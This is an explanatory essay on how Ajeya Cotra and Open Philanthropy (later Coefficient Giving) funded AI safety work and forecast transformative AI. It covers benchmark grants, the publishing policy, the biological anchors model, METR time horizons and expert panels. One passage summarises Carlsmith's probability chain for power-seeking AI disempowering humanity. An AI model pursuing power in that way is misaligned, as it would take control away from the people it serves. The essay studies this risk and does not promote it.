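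In practice Cotra compromised by deciding renewals and many incoming requests fairly quickly, on the old rules of thumb, and saving the deeper work for the question of how to find out what AI agents can do. In 2023 it was very unclear how soon agents would become useful. She invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard tests, and described in detail what a good one would look like, with examples of better and worse ones. Mostly she wanted much harder and more realistic tasks. This led to $25 million in grants. A broader invitation, covering work from surveys to randomised trials of AI's effects, led to another $2–3 million.

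Cotra sets out the case against her own method. Forming these views takes months of reading, talking and writing, which delays grants. Afterwards, the grantmaker will probably find that reasonable people still disagree, and will want to diversify anyway, so it might be better to rely on advisers from the start. She also accepts that a critic could say she should have put in far less effort and funded twice as much by picking the easiest good grants in ten different areas.

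She answers that studying the research changes the details of decisions. A grantmaker who understands it can work with scientists on the most useful version of their idea, and can suggest projects to them instead of waiting for applications. That seems right for the benchmarks, where much of her contribution was a clear account of what existing tests lacked. But it doesn't show that the result was worth more than the grants she could have made in the same time, and she says she may not be great at defending some of the benefits.

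She was "pretty happy" with how the benchmark programme turned out, but her attempt to run all of technical safety this way was "not a wild success". Karnofsky had left, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI and had other priorities, so they told her they were somewhat sceptical but she could go ahead. She found it hard to hire people for an approach she hadn't fully worked out, and suspects she might have finished the benchmark grants faster alone. She still thinks her arguments had a lot of merit. Her experience suggests that the method needs colleagues with the time and knowledge to argue back, and a fast-growing funder may have few of them.

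### Publishing less

In 2007 Karnofsky accused large foundations of arrogance for keeping their data and reasoning confidential. According to Cotra, Open Philanthropy at first planned to publish even the grants it turned down, with its reasons, and it wrote a blog post on the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers as candidates. Until September 2016, it published an in-depth account of most of its grants.

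That month, in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that this would no longer be the default. Open Philanthropy would still write about grants that were especially interesting or typical, and would list nearly all the others in a database with the amount, date and recipient. He thought near-complete explanations suited GiveWell, which asks the public to follow its recommendations, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly had to convince its own funders.

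AI was one of his main examples of how much work publishing took. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy, and they still only outlined his reasons. Readers who could not see the full case seldom had useful criticisms of it. Publishing could also do harm, by revealing a grantee's plans to political opponents or by making Open Philanthropy look alarmist about technology. It also added administrative work, because programme officers had once written a single document for colleagues and the public, but now other staff had to prepare a separate public version.

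By 2017 Karnofsky could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had changed Open Philanthropy's views. The useful criticism came from a few well-informed people, most of whom its staff knew personally. He acknowledged that he had valued public discussion more when he was an outsider who needed information, and that he now valued it less partly because he could usually get what he wanted in private. He did not think this was the main reason.

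Some readers objected that they had saved months of work by starting from Open Philanthropy's published research, and that its write-ups became more useful to others as it gained expertise, even if it learned less from the replies. Others asked where well-informed critics would come from, since many had presumably become interested through something they read. Karnofsky replied that this was a reason to publish enough to attract such people, but not to explain everything. Another reader complained that he had given no examples of actual damage. Karnofsky agreed there had been little so far and said he was trying to avoid risks.

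The readers' first objection seems the strongest, because it concerns people whose benefit never appears in the funder's own accounts. Karnofsky did not deny that benefit, which was one of his reasons for continuing to publish as much as he did.

GiveWell itself cut back less, and for a different reason. In October 2023 it decided to publish fewer notes from its research conversations, explaining that it was now publishing more pages on its grants and on the programmes it had assessed. Those pages set out what GiveWell believed and why, so the notes mattered less. The change is reasonable for donors who want to check a recommendation, but worse for researchers who want to know what an expert said and might draw a different conclusion from it.

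Cotra thinks that openness was most useful when effective altruists were mainly trying to persuade people to give differently. Wealthy donors and people like her trusted GiveWell partly because it was so frank. Once the movement had money and was trying to influence politics, frankness became riskier, because donors wanted privacy and opponents went looking for embarrassing documents. Open Philanthropy also had to be more careful than the groups it funded, because so many of them would suffer if it got into trouble. Cotra now calls the original ambitions "absolutely insane", but says that in her heart she still wants them. Having "absolutely nothing to hide" had been a large part of what motivated her, and it became a smaller part of the job each year.

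### How Coefficient Giving explains its AI grants now

Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025 was larger than the OpenAI grant. Alexander Berger, speaking to Smith, justified grants like this largely by the lack of other funding, saying that Redwood's kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Several governments have set up AI safety institutes but have struggled to keep staff, and Berger doesn't think companies should be left to regulate themselves. Philanthropy can pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire some of those experts.

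This is the old argument from neglectedness, and a version of GiveWell's question about what would have happened without the money for the nets. GiveWell could work out an answer from the Global Fund's budget, whereas Berger has to rely on judgement. That judgement is fairly safe here, since Coefficient Giving helped to start Redwood and still finances it. How much Redwood's work reduces the chance of a catastrophe, if at all, is as hard to estimate as the invented probabilities above.

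Open Philanthropy has told outsiders less about its reasons for funding Redwood than about its reasons for funding OpenAI. When it made four earlier grants to Redwood, totaling $9.42 million, it briefly described the group as a new institution working on AI alignment and noted that this work fell within its focus on AI risk. For OpenAI, it had explained its reasons, its doubts and the questions it would ask later.

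Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, so the Redwood grant was less than 4% of the year's total. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) wrote that the organisation had learned about "the compounding value of early bets" from a decade of grantmaking, and that he did not want it to lose its willingness to bet on neglected and sometimes weird topics as it grew. Hits-based giving should produce some impressive early bets but also a great many failures, and the successes have to be large enough to make up for them. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed checking this by going through past grants and counting the hits, and offered $1,500 for doing so.

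## How did GiveWell's way of reasoning shape AI forecasting?

Open Philanthropy explained fewer of its grants after 2016, but it still wanted readers of its research to see what a conclusion was based on and how confident the author was in each part. It called this reasoning transparency. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI to work at Open Philanthropy, wrote a guide to it (Muehlhauser 2017). He advised opening a report with a summary that links to the fuller argument, showing which considerations matter most, and stating the author's confidence in each major claim and the kind of support it has.

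His model was a GiveWell review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which had 125 endnotes, a list of open questions and some indication of the basis for nearly every substantive claim. He called this an extreme case that would probably take most analysts more effort than it was worth.

A quicker way to be open about evidence is to briefly note its limits. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote that one way of measuring sleep "supposedly" agreed with another, and added that he hadn't checked. He also guessed what some new trials would cost and said he based the numbers on vague memories of conversations. In a report on consciousness, he warned that he had held his four main assumptions before he began, so readers shouldn't treat them as findings.

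Two of his examples of stated confidence were forecasts about AI. One was his own 70% confidence interval for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, which ran from 10 to 120 years. He called it unstable and uncertain, which was admirably frank, but a funder can't plan much around such an interval. The other was Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

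### Why a grantmaker made its own forecasts

A funder that wants a field of research in place before transformative AI arrives needs some idea of how long it has. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy's own staff to work this out, whereas Cotra thinks other leaders would have paid outsiders to do it. He also wanted to know how fast things would move once transformative AI arrived, and exactly how AI might take over.

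The reports that followed often split a large question into smaller ones and put a number on each. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, another researcher there, estimated the risk that power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He listed six steps that would all have to happen and gave each a probability. These included a 65% chance that building the relevant systems would become possible and affordable, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that were still attractive to use. Multiplying the six probabilities gave about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

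Readers can substitute their own numbers, as with a GiveWell model. But a long chain of steps tends to produce a low overall probability even when every step is likely, so six steps at 80% each come to about 26%.

### How biological anchors works

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. According to the research group Epoch AI, its method treats computation as the key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra could therefore ask when somebody would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model, rather than when machines would be clever enough.

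She first had to estimate how much computation that was, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Nobody had built such a model, so she used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors". The smallest is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, which is roughly 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 10^24 operations. The largest is all the computation animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations, or 10^17 times the smallest.

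Three of the anchors in between assume a neural network that does about as much processing per second as a brain, and differ in how long its training tasks are. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run research projects might get it only after months or years, and would use far more computation per lesson. The remaining anchor bases the network's number of parameters on the size of the human genome.

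Cotra then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | 20% |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | 15% |
| Human genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| None of these, because the requirement is higher | 10% |

The other three inputs change over time. Better algorithms reduce the computation required, better chips make computation cheaper, and developers become willing to spend more on a single training run. For each year, the model estimates the probability that the largest affordable run is big enough to produce transformative AI. In 2020 it gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Open Philanthropy described the report as informal, but Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that it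 was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

### A worked example

A simplified case with a single requirement shows how the parts combine. Suppose training a transformative model would take 10^32 operations in 2020, and better algorithms halve that number every 3 years. A dollar buys 10^17 operations in 2020, and that figure doubles every 2.5 years. The biggest developer spends $1 billion on one training run in 2025, and its spending doubles every 2 years.

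| Year | Operations required | Operations affordable | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.1 × 10^31 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 79,000-fold |
| 2030 | 9.9 × 10^30 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 1,100-fold |
| 2035 | 3.1 × 10^30 | 2.0 × 10^29 | 15-fold |
| 2038 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.2-fold |
| 2039 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 2.5 × 10^30 | none |

The lines cross in about 2038. Each year, better algorithms contribute a third of a doubling, cheaper computation contributes 0.4 and higher spending contributes 0.5, for a total of about 1.23 doublings. At that rate, the 2025 shortfall of a little over 16 doublings takes about 13 years to close.

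If the true requirement is a thousand times larger, that adds only ten doublings, or about 8 years. The method's most attractive feature is that a very bad guess about biology has a limited effect on the date. The date is much more sensitive to the rates of change. If algorithms had halved the requirement every year from 2020 instead of every three years, the lines would cross in late 2031.

### What the model shares with GiveWell's

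Cotra's biological anchors model closely resembles a GiveWell cost-effectiveness analysis. Both are spreadsheets that break a seemingly unanswerable question into parts that people can debate separately. Both also require a judgement that no data can supply. GiveWell has to decide the moral weight of averting a death, and Cotra had to decide how much weight each anchor deserves.

Surveyors can count how many nets are still hanging, but Cotra had nothing comparable to count to find out whether the medium-task anchor deserved a weight of 30% or 10%. One common complaint about the report is therefore that a date like 2052 looks like a measurement when it is largely a guess. The usual defence is that anyone who forecasts AI is guessing, and a spreadsheet at least shows where the guesses are. A critic might reply that this is a better reason to use the spreadsheet than to trust the date.

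Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec had already used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also expected the decisive advances to come from new ways of building AI, which nobody could put into a trend line beforehand.

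Karnofsky replied to sceptics on his blog, Cold Takes. He had called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative, "with some caveats", in *Forecasting transformative AI*. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method was still useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might come. If even very demanding assumptions put it within the century, a funder has reason to prepare. Rough limits were probably enough for Open Philanthropy in 2020, when it needed to know whether AI deserved a lot of money. They are less useful to someone choosing between a project that produces results in two years and one that takes ten.

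### How the forecast looks in 2026

Cotra has repeatedly moved her forecasts earlier. In August 2022 she put her median for transformative AI at about 2040, having lowered her bar for what counted as transformative and come to think it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any job done remotely by computer. These milestones differ a little, so the dates are not perfectly comparable, but the shift toward earlier dates is clear.

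Cotra's shorter-range forecasts are easier to score. METR, where she now works, measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026 the record on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of staying below about 15 and a 20% chance of passing about 40. By early March a new model had been estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She warned that the estimate was noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

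In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's January guess was a bit low by those figures but well inside her range, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact. The biological anchors model can't be scored this way because it doesn't predict task length, but progress this fast fits the early part of its range much better than the middle.

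The record on algorithms fits the forecasting model less well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at something, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the worked example, a developer in 2026 could afford more than seven times that many, but the requirement for transformative AI would still be tens of thousands of times larger than what the developer could afford. Either the requirement was far too high, or algorithms have reduced it much faster than by half every three years, or current models are still a very long way from transformative. The last is hard to believe now that AI does much of the work of AI research.

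In a small experiment, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using public methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the computation needed for a given result fell about 44-fold in six years, halving roughly every 13 months. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the rate for leading models could be quite different.

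Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test ideas. So Cotra was right to make it central, but a model that mostly tracks the size of the final training run misses much of what researchers use computation for.

The 2020 model also left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. In the model, algorithms improved at a steady rate until they approached a limit. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in a 2023 report, and by late 2026 it was central to Cotra's thinking. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining. Prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

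That same month, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably now mostly because of AI. She used this finding to estimate how much the company's researchers had sped up. Capability depends on both algorithms and training computation, so if only algorithms had sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Research on algorithms needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computers takes about four times as much labour, and tripling it takes about nine times as much. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

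This is much the same style of argument as in 2020, with a chain of explicit assumptions that readers can dispute. But as Cotra told her readers, most of the evidence that the METR investigators found most informative is redacted, and she hadn't seen it. A writer can follow Muehlhauser's advice and still be unable to show readers evidence that a company keeps secret.

### Asking many people instead

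The Forecasting Research Institute, which Josh Rosenberg heads, collects forecasts from many people rather than building one model. This approach owes more to the psychologist Philip Tetlock than to GiveWell. Tetlock's tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who predicted world events unusually well, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they continued to do so for several years. The tournament questions were mostly about geopolitics and had answers fairly soon, so it's less clear that the same skill helps with a question about 2050.

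The Institute started its panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Over the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one early result. It had asked people to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. A person might expect 20% of the panel to choose a scenario without thinking that scenario is 20% likely. After readers objected, the Institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

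The panel's best-known dates need similar care. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Here, artificial general intelligence means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

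The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median respondent in each group thought this 80% likely, so a typical expert would put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 at roughly half of that, or 40%. The date is close to Cotra's 2052, but mostly by coincidence, since the milestones differ and Cotra had long since revised her estimate.

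The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with a median of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly matching both forecasts. For eight-hour tasks at the same reliability, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. If this measure doubled as quickly as METR's 50% measure, AI would reach eight hours in about five months.

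In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. Like Cotra, they were responding to the METR investigation, which the panel hadn't seen. Their milestone is also narrower, because a system could take over AI research while still worse than a good accountant or lawyer at parts of their jobs. Even so, these two well-informed groups expect very different things.

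One person's odd assumption can't move a panel's median very far, while a bad estimate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model affects every date it produces. But a reader can find that estimate, replace it and rerun the model. A panel's median of 2050 may combine forecasts from people who expect slow research with forecasts from people who expect fast research and slow adoption by business. The panelists' written explanations help, but nobody can rerun them with a different input.

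A median can also change because different people answered, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters. The Institute likewise compares the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both its first and eighth surveys. Among the experts in that group, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%.

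The Institute and METR (2025) tried combining the two approaches. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems achieved certain results, and how that would affect society. The averages don't mean much with only 18 people. But answers to conditional questions can show whether two forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would happen next, which a single predicted date can't show.
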